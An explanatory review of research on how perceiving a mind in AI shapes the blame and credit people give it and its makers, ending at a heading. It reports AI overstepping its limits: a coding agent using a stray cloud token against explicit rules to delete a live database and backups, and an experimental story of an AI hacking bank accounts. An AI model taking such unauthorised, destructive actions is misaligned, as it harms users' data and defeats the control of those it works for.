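# How seeing a mind in AI affects the credit and blame it gets

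## What does it mean to see a mind in an AI, and to credit or blame it?

Mind attribution, which psychologists also call mind perception, is the judgement that something can think, plan or feel, whether or not it really can. People make this judgement about other people, pets, God and AI systems. Psychologists study it partly because it is linked to moral judgements about who is at fault for a harm, who deserves recognition for a success and whose suffering matters. An AI system seldom produces a result alone. People build it, deploy it and give it the task, so seeing a mind in it may also affect how those people are judged.

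In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes and runs commands toward a goal that a person has set. This one was the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. The backups were lost too. All this took about nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

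Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed both Cursor running Claude and Railway's infrastructure. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* points to PocketOS's own part, since the company ran the agent against live infrastructure when it could have kept it strictly in a test environment. Brinsa adds that the agent broke explicit safety rules PocketOS had given it, and that Railway's platform did not require a second step before the deletion. The agent itself wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated.

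So there is a case for blaming the agent, its user and its makers. Brinsa sorts the human parties into developers, who build a system and set its default behaviour; deployers, who decide where it runs and what it can access; and users, who make the immediate request. PocketOS was both deployer and user. Many workplaces also have an overseer, whose job is to check what the system does, but nobody checked this command before it ran.

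### Two dimensions of perceived mind

Most research on the subject starts from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The researchers collected 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters, including a fetus, a five-year-old girl, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters on a single question, such as which was more able to feel pain. Eighteen of the questions were about mental capacities. The researchers averaged the answers for each character and looked for capacities that rose and fell together across characters.

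Two clusters of mental capacities accounted for nearly all the variation. The larger, called experience, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The other, called agency, included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Both describe people's judgements, so "perceived experience" and "perceived agency" are safer terms. The same entity can rate high on one and low on the other. Respondents gave God a great deal of agency and little experience. They gave the robot Kismet a moderate amount of agency, between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old, and about as much experience as a dead person.

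The same survey linked these dimensions to morality. Respondents judged which of two characters would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death, and their answers correlated strongly with perceived agency (0.82) but only weakly with perceived experience (0.22). Judgments of which character it would be more painful to harm correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues connected these results to an old philosophical distinction between moral agents, whose actions can be right or wrong, and moral patients, which others can treat rightly or wrongly. On their account, perceived agency brings responsibility and perceived experience brings moral concern.

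The evidence in the original paper is weaker than the proposal's great influence suggests. Only one of the 13 characters was a machine. "Morality" is one of the seven capacities that make up agency, so some of the link between agency and deserving punishment comes from how the researchers built the scale. Other psychologists have proposed one, three or five dimensions instead of two. The distinction is still useful for AI. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, stress that a person can credit a system with competence or agency without supposing it has feelings or a welfare of its own.

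### How a judgement of blame forms

A correlation between agency and punishment doesn't explain how people get from thinking that something can plan to thinking that it is at fault. The most detailed explanation is the Path Model of Blame, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) developed in *A Theory of Blame* for human wrongdoers. In this model, the person judging asks a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question.

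The process begins when someone notices an event that violates a norm, such as the destruction of a database. The person then asks whether an agent caused it. If lightning had struck the data centre, Crane might have been furious, but there would have been nobody to blame. For an agent to be blamed, Malle and colleagues also require that the norm apply to the agent, and that the agent can understand and remember norms and adjust its behaviour to them. Infants don't meet these requirements, and people blame them little or not at all. An AI's perceived mind seems most likely to matter at this step, because understanding a rule and controlling one's conduct by it are close to what Gray and colleagues mean by agency. People who think the AI doesn't meet the requirements may still look for someone else to blame, just as onlookers in an example from Malle and colleagues quickly search for the owner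 of a dog that bites a child in the park.

People next consider whether the agent acted intentionally. In ordinary usage, people call an act intentional when the agent wanted an outcome, believed the act would lead to it, meant to do it, had the skill and was aware of what it was doing. If they judge the act intentional, they consider the agent's reasons. Good reasons, such as self-defence, can remove most of the blame, and selfish or vengeful ones add to it. The PocketOS deletion shows that intention is awkward to judge in software. The agent issued a delete command to fix a credential problem, so in one sense the deletion was intentional. But two readers could easily disagree about whether anything in the agent amounted to meaning to destroy the company's live data.

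If the person judges the event unintentional, they stop considering the agent's reasons and ask whether it had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so. Capacity includes both the ability to foresee the event and the physical means to stop it. A company that leaves a powerful token in a stray file is open to blame on both counts, since guarding credentials is its job and it could have done so. The answers are less obvious for Railway and Anthropic. The same ideas also appear in what AI systems write. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* described how Claude deleted a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago, who later recovered them through Dropbox. Claude's apology attributed the loss to "my own carelessness", a criticism that applies to unintentional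 acts and presupposes both a duty to take care and the ability to take it.

Malle and colleagues tested the order in which people seek information when they assign blame. In one experiment, people read about bad events and could ask whatever they liked before assigning blame. They mostly asked about causes first. Once they knew that an agent had caused the event, they asked whether the act was intentional, and if it was, they asked about the agent's reasons. In another experiment, people were offered pieces of information and accepted or refused each one, some with only two seconds to decide, and the same order appeared. A third experiment tested how people revise their blame. Participants read, for instance, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident. Those who then learned Eric's reason for doing it had to switch to seeing the act as intentional, and they revised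 their blame more slowly than those whose new information required no such switch.

The evidence is weakest on obligation. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that most studies hold it constant, with a protagonist who plainly ought to have prevented the harm. That gap matters for AI because people may well disagree about whether a program can have obligations at all. The order of these judgments is also disputed. In a published reply, *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman suggests that blame may form through a back-and-forth process, in which people think about how things might have gone otherwise and revise their view of the cause. If so, a reader who already dislikes AI companies might blame Anthropic first and then see it as more of a cause.

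### Cause, blame, credit and liability

Researchers have used "responsibility" to mean causing an event, having a duty, acting intentionally, being an appropriate target of moral judgement, or simply blame. Malle and colleagues called it a "hopelessly equivocal concept" and left the word out of their model. A person who kills in self-defence, for example, is responsible in some of these senses but blameless. Experiments on AI often ask about responsibility anyway, so it helps to distinguish four things.

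Something is causally responsible for an event if it helped bring the event about. The delete command, the stray token and the missing confirmation step all helped cause the loss at PocketOS, and a person can accept this without blaming anyone.

To blame someone or something is to hold them at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes blame as a response to something bad about a person or their behaviour. The response may be a belief, an emotion such as resentment, a rebuke or a sanction. Malle and colleagues distinguish blame from the judgement that an act was wrong. "Deleting the database was wrong" is about the act, whereas "The agent is to blame" is about the agent, and anyone who says it should give the listener some reasons.

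To credit someone or something is to treat them as deserving recognition for a good outcome. Credit is not simply the opposite of blame. In an example from Gerstenberg (2018), a goalkeeper gets more credit for saving a shot nobody expected him to reach than for an expected save, because people infer from the unexpected save that he is skilled. By the same reasoning, an AI could get more credit for a surprising success than for a routine one, because people learn something from it about what the system can do.

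Legal liability is a question for courts and regulators, and their answer can differ from the answers to all the other questions. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Brinsa, who recounts the remarks, points out that no rule, statute or court holding supports them. Even if courts adopted Ferguson's view, people could still blame the agent.

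### How much mind people see in real systems

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, ran the broadest comparison of actual AI products. Their 975 US participants matched the national population on age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant saw a random 13 of 26 entities, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each. Fourteen of the 26 were AI systems, and the other twelve ranged from a plate and a river to a corporation, a chimpanzee and an adult human.

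Participants answered two questions for each scale, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("a great deal"). The agency questions were about making plans and working towards goals, and about self-control. The experience questions were about pain and pleasure. For moral agency, participants rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a negative outcome. For moral patiency, they answered two matching questions about how others should treat the entity.

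| Scale | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Lowest of all 26 | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy: 21.9 | Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy: 39.4 | Rock: 4.0 | 93.7 |
| Experience | Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner: 4.9 | Jennie: 16.9 | Plate: 3.6 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Roomba: 23.2 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car: 54.6 | Plate: 9.3 | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba: 18.4 | Jennie: 35.9 | Rock: 11.7 | 95.4 |

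Participants rated the AIs low to moderate on agency, which covered planning and self-control. Several scored about the same as a chicken, and Cicero did not differ significantly from a toddler. The AIs scored near the bottom on experience, with ChatGPT rated no more capable of pain and pleasure than a rock. Ratings of moral agency were higher than either and varied much more between systems. The Tesla scored about the same as a chimpanzee on moral agency, but well below a corporation.

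AIs rank differently on perceived mind and moral agency, so perceived mind can't be the whole basis for holding them responsible. Cicero had the highest perceived agency of all the AIs, but on moral agency it scored above only Roomba and the chess and Go program AlphaZero. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the kind of harm a system could do also matters, since a car can kill someone and a Diplomacy program like Cicero cannot. In their statistical model of the 14 AIs, ten extra points of perceived agency went with about 2.8 extra points of moral agency, and ten extra points of experience with about 2.6, but the two together explained only 11% of the variation in moral agency ratings. An AI with zero on both would still have a predicted moral agency score of about 32. The contribution from experience is surprising on Gray and colleagues' account, which ties responsibility to agency. Among the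 entities that were not AIs, experience added almost nothing to moral agency once the model took agency into account.

These are correlations between ratings that the same people gave on the same page, so they cannot show whether seeing more mind in an AI makes people blame it more. Neither of the two questions on the moral agency scale is directly about blame or praise. One is about the wrongness of an act and the other about the responsibility of an agent, which Malle and colleagues treat as separate judgements. Some participants may also have been thinking of Tesla the company when they rated the Tesla car. Based on a supplementary analysis, Ladak and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain their results, but they could not rule it out.

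The ratings are also getting old. The systems rated included AgentGPT, an early program for breaking a goal into subtasks, and participants gave it somewhat more agency than ChatGPT. But AgentGPT only distantly resembles a 2026 agent that can find a credential and use it to delete a company's storage. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) reports newer ratings from passers-by recruited at fairs, shopping venues and a museum. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated AI in general at 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. After chatting for 15 minutes with a companion character on the app Replika, they rated that character at 3.92 for agency and 2.29 for experience.

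The gap between agency and experience remains, and perceived experience was still low after 15 minutes of conversation with a companion chatbot. The agency figure is not good evidence of a rise since the earlier study, because Banks and Li used a longer list of capacities and an agreement scale. Before the chat, they also told half the participants that the companion had a mind and the other half that it had none, so the averages afterward combine two groups. Neither study measured how people see a current coding agent.

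### Shares and separate scales

Results about blame depend heavily on how the question is asked, and two kinds of measure can give opposite impressions of the same opinions. Some researchers use separate scales, where participants rate each party on its own, and others use a share measure, where participants divide 100% of the responsibility among the parties.

In an invented example, people rate how much they blame an AI and the company that runs it, each from 0 to 10. They give the AI 2 and the company 6. When the AI seems to have more of a mind, they give it 3 and still give the company 6. The company's share of the total blame falls from 75% (6 out of 8) to 67% (6 out of 9), even though people blame it as much as before. A researcher who had only the shares might report that a more humanlike AI shields the company from blame.

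Shares can also hide a change. If the AI's rating rises from 2 to 3 and the company's from 6 to 9, everyone is angrier at both, but the split is still 25% to 75%. Shares also depend on how many parties are listed. Adding a cloud provider with a rating of 4 to the first version lowers the company's share from 75% to 50%, although its own rating is still 6.

Share measures are appropriate when an insurer or a court must apportion damages, because the sum is fixed and one party's gain is another's loss. Blame has no fixed total, so a claim that it has moved from a company to an AI needs evidence that the company's own rating went down.

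### Four comparisons under one name

Writers on AI and responsibility often report an "asymmetry" between credit and blame, or between people and machines. The word covers at least four comparisons:

- An AI against a human for the same act. Ladak and colleagues describe an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which a person, a corporation or a robot chose a fertilizer that polluted the groundwater. Participants blamed the robot to some degree, but less than the other two.
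- An AI's success against its failure. The system stays the same and the outcome changes, and the question is whether the credit it gets for a good result matches the blame it gets for a bad one.
- The user's credit against the user's blame. The credit–blame asymmetry, in the strict sense, is the claim that people who work with AI earn less credit when things go well and keep their blame when things go badly.
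- Oneself against others. A user may judge their own part in a result more kindly than an onlooker would. Crane's list of culprits began with the agent and the cloud provider, while TechSpot brought up how PocketOS had used the agent, though one incident cannot show that this was bias.

An asymmetry in one of these comparisons does not imply an asymmetry in another. Suppose that a doctor reads scans with the help of an AI, and onlookers rate each party on a separate scale from 0 to 10. They might give the AI 5 for credit when the diagnosis is right and 5 for blame when it is wrong, and give the doctor 3 for credit and 7 for blame. Only the doctor's ratings are asymmetric. A share measure with only these two parties cannot produce that result. If the AI receives 40% of the credit and 30% of the blame, the doctor must receive 60% and 70%, so any asymmetry for the AI creates an equal and opposite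 one for the doctor.

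## Are an AI's successes and failures judged alike?

The answer depends on whether researchers compare an AI's success with its own failure or compare an AI with a human. When they compare it with a human, the results also depend on who else is in the story. Much of the evidence is about cars.

### A warning at a junction

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) compared how people judge an AI's success and its failure, using a short story about driving. A driver reaches a junction in bad visibility while another car, which has priority, approaches from the right. The driver has an AI assistant that gives warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The researchers varied whether the assistant was active and whether the cars crashed. Each of the 746 participants read one version and rated the driver and the assistant separately, scoring their agreement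 with statements such as "The sensory AI-assistant deserves blame for the accident" from −100 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement).

| Average difference in responsibility ratings, in points | Crash | No crash |
|---|---|---|
| Driver: AI active compared with inactive | −28 | −43 |
| AI: active compared with inactive | +47 | +137 |
| Active AI compared with its driver | −68 | +14 |

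Participants held the assistant more responsible and the driver less responsible when the assistant was active, whatever the outcome, but the assistant's rating rose far more when the driver avoided the crash. They rated an active assistant 86 points more responsible for an avoided crash than for a crash, while the driver's rating differed by only 3 points. They held the driver much more responsible than the assistant after a crash, but held the two about equally responsible when there was no crash. Ratings of blame, praise and causal influence followed the same pattern. Participants held an assistant that spoke no more responsible than one that vibrated, although a voice might have made it seem more like a person.

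In a follow-up, 194 people read the crash story with a device that contained no AI. Dolan (2023), in *Held responsible, yet mere tools*, identifies the device as state-of-the-art fog lights. Participants held working fog lights no more responsible than broken ones. The working lights' average rating was 14 points lower, but this difference was not reliable in the researchers' statistical model. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility between a driver and a device only when the device contains AI.

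The evidence supports that conclusion well for the device but less well for the driver. The driver's rating fell by 28 points with a working AI and by 17 points with working fog lights, but the margins of error overlap. Fog lights also do a different job, because they light the road and leave the driver to notice the other car. The follow-up covered only the crash, so we can't tell from it whether people would credit fog lights for an avoided one.

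In both experiments participants strongly agreed that the device was a tool. They agreed just as strongly when the AI assistant was active, yet they still gave it responsibility. This is some evidence against the idea that people must see something as an agent before they hold it responsible, but it isn't decisive, since someone can call an assistant a tool and still think it has a few mental abilities.

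### Why the assistant got more credit than blame

Longin and colleagues suggest that people have looser standards for credit than for blame. After a harmful outcome, people want to identify who was at fault, and they demand more evidence of intention and moral agency before blaming anyone. If nothing bad has happened, they can credit a machine without thinking hard about whether it qualifies. This fits the Path Model's requirements for blaming an agent. But the experiment did not test the suggestion, and Longin told Dolan that it was speculation.

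The asymmetry may have nothing to do with AI. Longin and colleagues point to a 2015 paper by Palmeira, Spassova and Keh, who found that people give human advisers more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones. A version of the junction story in which a human passenger gives the warning would help to test this, but the experiments did not include one.

Another, simpler explanation is that the crash may not have been the AI's failure. In their abstract, Longin and colleagues tie the AI's credit and blame to what the human "manages or fails to do". Participants could easily suppose that the assistant gave the same correct warning in both versions and that the driver used it in only one. In that case the assistant did its job both times, and it is unsurprising that participants would credit it for the avoided crash and excuse it for the collision. An assistant that gave a false warning,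 or gave none when it should have, might get plenty of blame.

A smaller weakness is that the researchers recruited the crash and no-crash groups in separate stages instead of randomly assigning participants to read about one outcome or the other. The two groups were similar in age and education.

### Good news, bad news and visible errors

*Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) reports ten studies of how consumers react when a company makes a favourable or unfavourable decision about them, such as accepting or rejecting an application. Contrary to managers' predictions, consumers reacted less positively to a favourable decision when an algorithm made it than when a human did. This difference was smaller for unfavourable decisions.

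Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, explained the result in Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms*. People treat an acceptance as a sign of their own qualities, which is easier to believe when a person made the decision. After a rejection, they protect their self-esteem by blaming the decision-maker, "no matter who or what made the decision".

This doesn't contradict the junction experiment. Yalcin and colleagues compared an algorithm with a human, and their participants reacted to decisions about themselves. Longin and colleagues compared good and bad outcomes for the same AI, and their participants judged other people's crashes. An acceptance also differs from an avoided crash because the company may have accepted the wrong person, and a rejection may be correct. People can also be less pleased to hear good news from an algorithm and still think it did well.

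Older research on trust suggests that failures can weigh more than successes. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, describe it as a quick loss of confidence after an error, and add that people tend to reject even algorithms that are more accurate than humans. They worry that people might not accept a medical tool that outperforms doctors because its mistakes are judged more harshly or publicised more.

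Later authors have narrowed the claim. According to *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions*, a UCLA dissertation, most research on algorithm aversion examined forecasts and recommendations, and few researchers had studied decisions made by algorithms. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that people vary greatly in how much they tolerate algorithms as decision-makers. So a sharp loss of trust after one error is a tendency in some people and tasks, and it may not hold for every AI system.

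Trust is a judgement about whether to rely on a system in future, so it differs from blame, which is about who was at fault for something that has already happened. A cook who throws away an inaccurate oven thermometer no longer trusts it, but doesn't hold it at fault for the burnt dinner.

### The same mistake by a human and a machine

Two of the best-known experiments on driving seem to contradict each other. People blamed automated cars less than human drivers in one and more in the other.

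In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) wrote stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars have a primary driver, who drives, and a secondary driver, who watches and should intervene if the primary driver makes a mistake. Either can be a human or a machine. In Tesla's Autopilot, for example, the human watches the machine, and in Toyota's Guardian the machine watches the human. In the first two studies, participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death on separate 100-point scales, and the researchers analysed the two ratings together.

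In some stories, only the secondary driver makes a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian when the primary driver is on a safe course. Participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine, and in the first study the mistake added about 64 points to a driver's rating. In other stories, both drivers make a mistake, with the primary driver continuing towards the pedestrian and the secondary driver failing to intervene. In those stories, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine.

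The gap in blame between human and machine was much smaller in some later studies. It was about 11 points when the story looked like a newspaper article, and only 2.6 points when the researchers repeated that version with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. In that sample, 33 of the 40 demographic groups blamed the human more, but a difference of less than 3 points on a 100-point scale is a weak basis for predicting how a jury would decide.

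Awad and colleagues attribute the gap to the machine being blamed less when a human shares control. In the second study, a fully automated car that failed to swerve got a blame rating of 75.6 points. For the same failure, the machine got 59.5 when it was driving and a human was watching, and 48.5 when the roles were reversed. Each rating averages the answers of participants asked about the car and others asked about the company that made it. Awad and colleagues don't settle why the machine is blamed less when control is shared. They mention earlier research in which people preferred to explain events by someone's voluntary action rather than by a physical cause, but add that nobody knows whether an AI driver seems to be a voluntary actor or a physical cause.

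In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) had some participants read about human drivers who made mistakes and crashed, and others read about automated cars that made the same mistakes. Each car had only one driver, either a human or the automated system. The situations also varied in difficulty. Some were simple, some were more complex, and some were novel, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle.

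Participants blamed automated cars more than human drivers in studies of 198 and 317 people, though the result for simple situations in the second study was inconclusive. Blame also varied with the difficulty of the situation. In the second study, blame for human and automated drivers averaged about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Franklin and colleagues concede that the difference in blame between human and automated drivers may seem small on the same scale.

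Franklin and colleagues considered several explanations for the extra blame but did not settle on one. Participants thought mistakes slightly more likely from machines than from humans, so the extra blame does not seem to come from disappointment that a machine drove worse than expected. Participants might also hold machines to a higher standard, however well they expect them to drive. Consistent with this, people who trusted automated vehicles more also blamed them more, although trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

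The two experiments are compatible because they asked about different situations. Suppose people give 75 points of blame to an automated car that crashes on its own and 70 to a human who does the same. Franklin and colleagues would find that the machine gets more blame. Now suppose the human and the machine share the driving and both make a mistake. People's attitudes to machines haven't changed, but they give the machine only 55 points because a human could have prevented the crash, and they still give the human 70. Awad and colleagues would find that the human gets more blame.

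Hidalgo and colleagues proposed a different way to reconcile the results. In their four stories about a lone driver, a pedestrian or a dog runs into the road, or a falling tree makes the driver swerve and lose control. Participants judged a human driver's action more morally correct than a driverless car's. Hidalgo and colleagues pointed out that the accidents in their stories had outside causes, whereas the drivers in Awad and colleagues' stories made mistakes. But the drivers in Franklin and colleagues' stories also made mistakes, and the machine still got more blame. The presence or absence of a human co-driver fits all three results better.

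### When the AI is an agent instead of a car

No one seems to have repeated the driving experiments with a language model in place of the car. The closest recent work is *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). In its basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system does it by hacking bank accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average of 78 points of blame out of 100 and the user 45.

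The AI's high rating in the basic story came from its part in the events, including how free it was to choose its methods. It doesn't show that people blame AI more than humans. The user asked for something innocent, and the AI chose the crime. A later experiment swapped the roles, with the AI giving the instruction and the human doing the hacking. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when the two had performed the same action.

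Carro and Lagnado also list earlier studies, whose results are mixed. People put more responsibility on the AI in studies of driving, everyday collaboration and algorithmic recommendations. They judged humans and AI about equally in a study of healthcare, and they blamed the robot less in Stuart and Kneer's experiment on polluted groundwater. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites the two driving experiments to argue that whether AI gets more or less blame depends on the comparison.

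### Intentions for humans, outcomes for machines

Hidalgo and colleagues looked for a single principle behind such mixed results. They ran dozens of experiments in which 5,904 people in the United States read about an action attributed to either a human or a machine. The researchers concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

In one set of stories, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. The decision-maker, either a politician or an algorithm, can save half the town for certain or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. When the decision-maker took the risk, participants thought much better of the politician than of the algorithm, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. In the case of failure, they did so even though they considered the two decisions equally intentional. When the decision-maker chose to save half the town,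 participants judged the politician and the algorithm about equally.

The proposal explains the failure case well. Participants could give the politician credit for trying to save everyone, but they could judge the algorithm only by its bad result. The proposal explains the success case less well, because a machine judged by its outcome should be rated very highly after saving a whole town. Hidalgo and colleagues note that participants saw the politician's success as more intentional than the algorithm's, which may have earned the politician extra credit.

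The results were different for stories about discrimination, in which a human or an algorithm either treated minority candidates unfairly in hiring, university admissions, pay or policing, or corrected earlier unfairness. Participants tended to judge humans more harshly than machines for discriminating. They were also more willing to promote a human than a machine for correcting unfairness. These differences were mostly small, but they suggest that a human can get both more blame and more credit than a machine for the same acts.

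To test the principle across many stories, Hidalgo and colleagues fitted an equation to more than 27,000 responses:

wrongness = B₁ × harm + B₂ × intention + B₃ × harm × intention + a baseline + error

All three ratings run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 on the wrongness scale means neither right nor wrong. The last B is there because harm may matter more when an act is deliberate.

| | Harm (B₁) | Intention (B₂) | Harm × intention (B₃) |
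|---|---|---|---|
| Machine actions | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Human actions | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

People hold the damage from an accident against a machine more than against a person, but the difference nearly disappears when the act is deliberate. For an accident with an intention rating of 0.1, increasing the harm from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the predicted wrongness by about 0.23 for a machine and 0.14 for a human. For a deliberate act with an intention rating of 0.9, the same increase in harm adds 0.37 for a machine and 0.39 for a human.

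The finding is narrower than the slogan, because people judge humans by outcomes too. Harm alone explained over 40% of the variation in wrongness ratings for both humans and machines, while intention alone explained at most 2%. Intention matters mainly because it makes harm look worse. Hidalgo and colleagues also admit to a "heroic assumption". Participants' ratings of harm and intention depended on whether the story was about a human or a machine, so the equation cannot cleanly separate how people perceive harm and intention from how much weight they give each.

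Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested the idea again with 625 people from the United Kingdom. Participants read nine stories about Alice, who was a human for some and a machine for others. Harm again counted for more when Alice was a machine (a coefficient of 0.334, compared with 0.204 for humans). The replication was successful but not independent, since Hidalgo worked on both projects and eight of the nine stories came from the earlier research. The gap between humans and machines narrowed when the researchers described the machine as having more agency, but describing it as able to feel had no reliable effect.

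In the junction experiment, the outcome changed the AI's rating by 86 points and the driver's by 3. This difference seems to fit the same principle, but it is weak evidence about intentions if participants assumed that the warning was correct both times, because they would then have been judging what the assistant had contributed. Franklin and colleagues provide evidence against a strong version of the principle, in which people judge machines only by outcomes. Their participants blamed automated cars less for mistakes in harder situations, even though the cars crashed every time.

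These findings don't show that people generally blame AI more than they credit it. Longin and colleagues compared the two directly and found that people gave the AI more credit than blame, but their story involved a crash that may not have been the AI's fault. Most of the other experiments compare an AI with a human, which is a separate question.

| Comparison | Study | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| An AI's avoided crash against its crash | Longin and colleagues | More responsibility for the avoided crash |
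| Algorithm against human, favourable decision | Yalcin and colleagues | Warmer reaction to the human |
| Algorithm against human, unfavourable decision | Yalcin and colleagues | Smaller difference |
| Machine against human in the same car, both make mistakes | Awad and colleagues | More blame for the human |
| Machine against human, each driving alone | Franklin and colleagues | More blame for the machine |
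| Algorithm against politician, risky rescue that succeeds or fails | Hidalgo and colleagues | Better opinion of the politician either way |
| Algorithm against human, discrimination | Hidalgo and colleagues | Slightly harsher judgement of the human |
| AI against human, same act with roles swapped | Carro and Lagnado | More causal responsibility for the human |

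## Does seeing more mind in an AI change the blame and credit it gets?

To test whether seeing more mind in an AI changes how much people blame it, several researchers have kept the AI and the harm the same and changed only how the AI comes across, usually by rewriting the few sentences that describe it. Comparing a machine with a human can't answer the question, because the two differ in far more than how much mind people see in them. Most of the researchers found that people blame the AI somewhat more when they see more mind in it. They disagree about whether anyone else then gets less blame.

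### An AI with a dog and a favourite film

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports three studies about AI systems that had done something plainly wrong. Participants answered in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

In the first study, 180 people each read three of five stories inspired by real incidents. In one, a photo program tagged a user's African American friends as gorillas. In another, an AI gave people of high social status priority for COVID-19 vaccines. Participants rated the AI's mind from 1 to 7 on three questions about agency (awareness of its surroundings, planning and making intentional decisions) and two about experience (emotions and personality). They also divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government.

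People who saw more mind in the AI gave it a larger share of the responsibility, with correlations of 0.36 for agency and 0.39 for experience. In Joo's statistical model, one extra point of perceived mind went with 3.8 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company, while the shares of the programmer and the government did not reliably change. The AI's share and its mind ratings were both near the bottom of their scales. On average, participants gave it 7.8% of the responsibility, compared with 40.5% for the programmer and 34.8% for the company, and rated its agency at 2.5 and its experience at 1.6.

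Other researchers have found weaker links or none. In the mock-juror study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, perceived agency and experience correlated with blame for the AI at only 0.12 and 0.11. In a set of 2026 experiments on teams of people and AI, perceived mind did not explain the results. The blame may also have come before the perception of mind, since people disgusted by the photo program could have seen more intention in it because of their disgust.

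Joo therefore changed the description of the AI in the other two studies. In the second, 163 people read about the vaccine decision, about an AI that censored important news, or about both. Some read only that a university had developed an AI to distribute vaccines. Others read a description of the AI as Tay, a tall 30-year-old male who enjoys reading and hiking, likes coffee, has a dog and whose favorite film is *Star Wars*. Participants then rated each party's fault on a separate scale from 1 to 7.

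In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The humanlike version was called Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar, has situational awareness and can make intentional decisions. This story also described what the company, the programmer and the AI's management team had done. Participants again divided 100% of the responsibility.

| Party | Second study: plain AI | Second study: humanlike AI | Third study: plain AI | Third study: humanlike AI |
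|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| AI management team | not included | not included | 31.0% | 30.1% |

The humanlike AI got more blame in both studies. The second study is better evidence because the difference in blame for the AI was statistically significant in an ordinary test (p = .02).

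The evidence from the third study is weaker than it first appears. Joo reports p-values of .04 for the rise in the AI's blame and .045 for the fall in the company's, just under the usual cut-off of .05. Both come from one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in only one direction and so halve the p-value. Two-tailed tests would give about .08 and .09. A one-tailed test is defensible for the AI, since Joo predicted that its blame would rise, but harder to defend for the company, because Joo expected some other party to benefit without predicting which.

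The sample was also small for an effect of this size. Joo planned for a difference of half a standard deviation but found one of about a third, which would take roughly 130 people per group to detect reliably. Each group had about 50, so the AI's true gain could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about nine percentage points.

The biography described vaccine software as tall and owning a dog, so participants may have taken it as a joke, or as a hint that the researcher wanted them to treat the program as a person. Tay was also the name of a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious for racist posts in 2016. But participants liked and trusted the humanlike Tay about as much as the plain AI and felt no more threatened by it, so the chatbot's bad reputation probably doesn't explain the result.

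The statement that Tony "can make intentional decisions" nearly repeats one of the questions Joo used to check whether people saw more mind in it, so participants could have scored higher on that check just by repeating what they had read. The statement also suggests that Tony showed the videos on purpose, which would increase the blame for almost any wrongdoer, so the detail about the guitar may have had no effect.

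### What the robot knew

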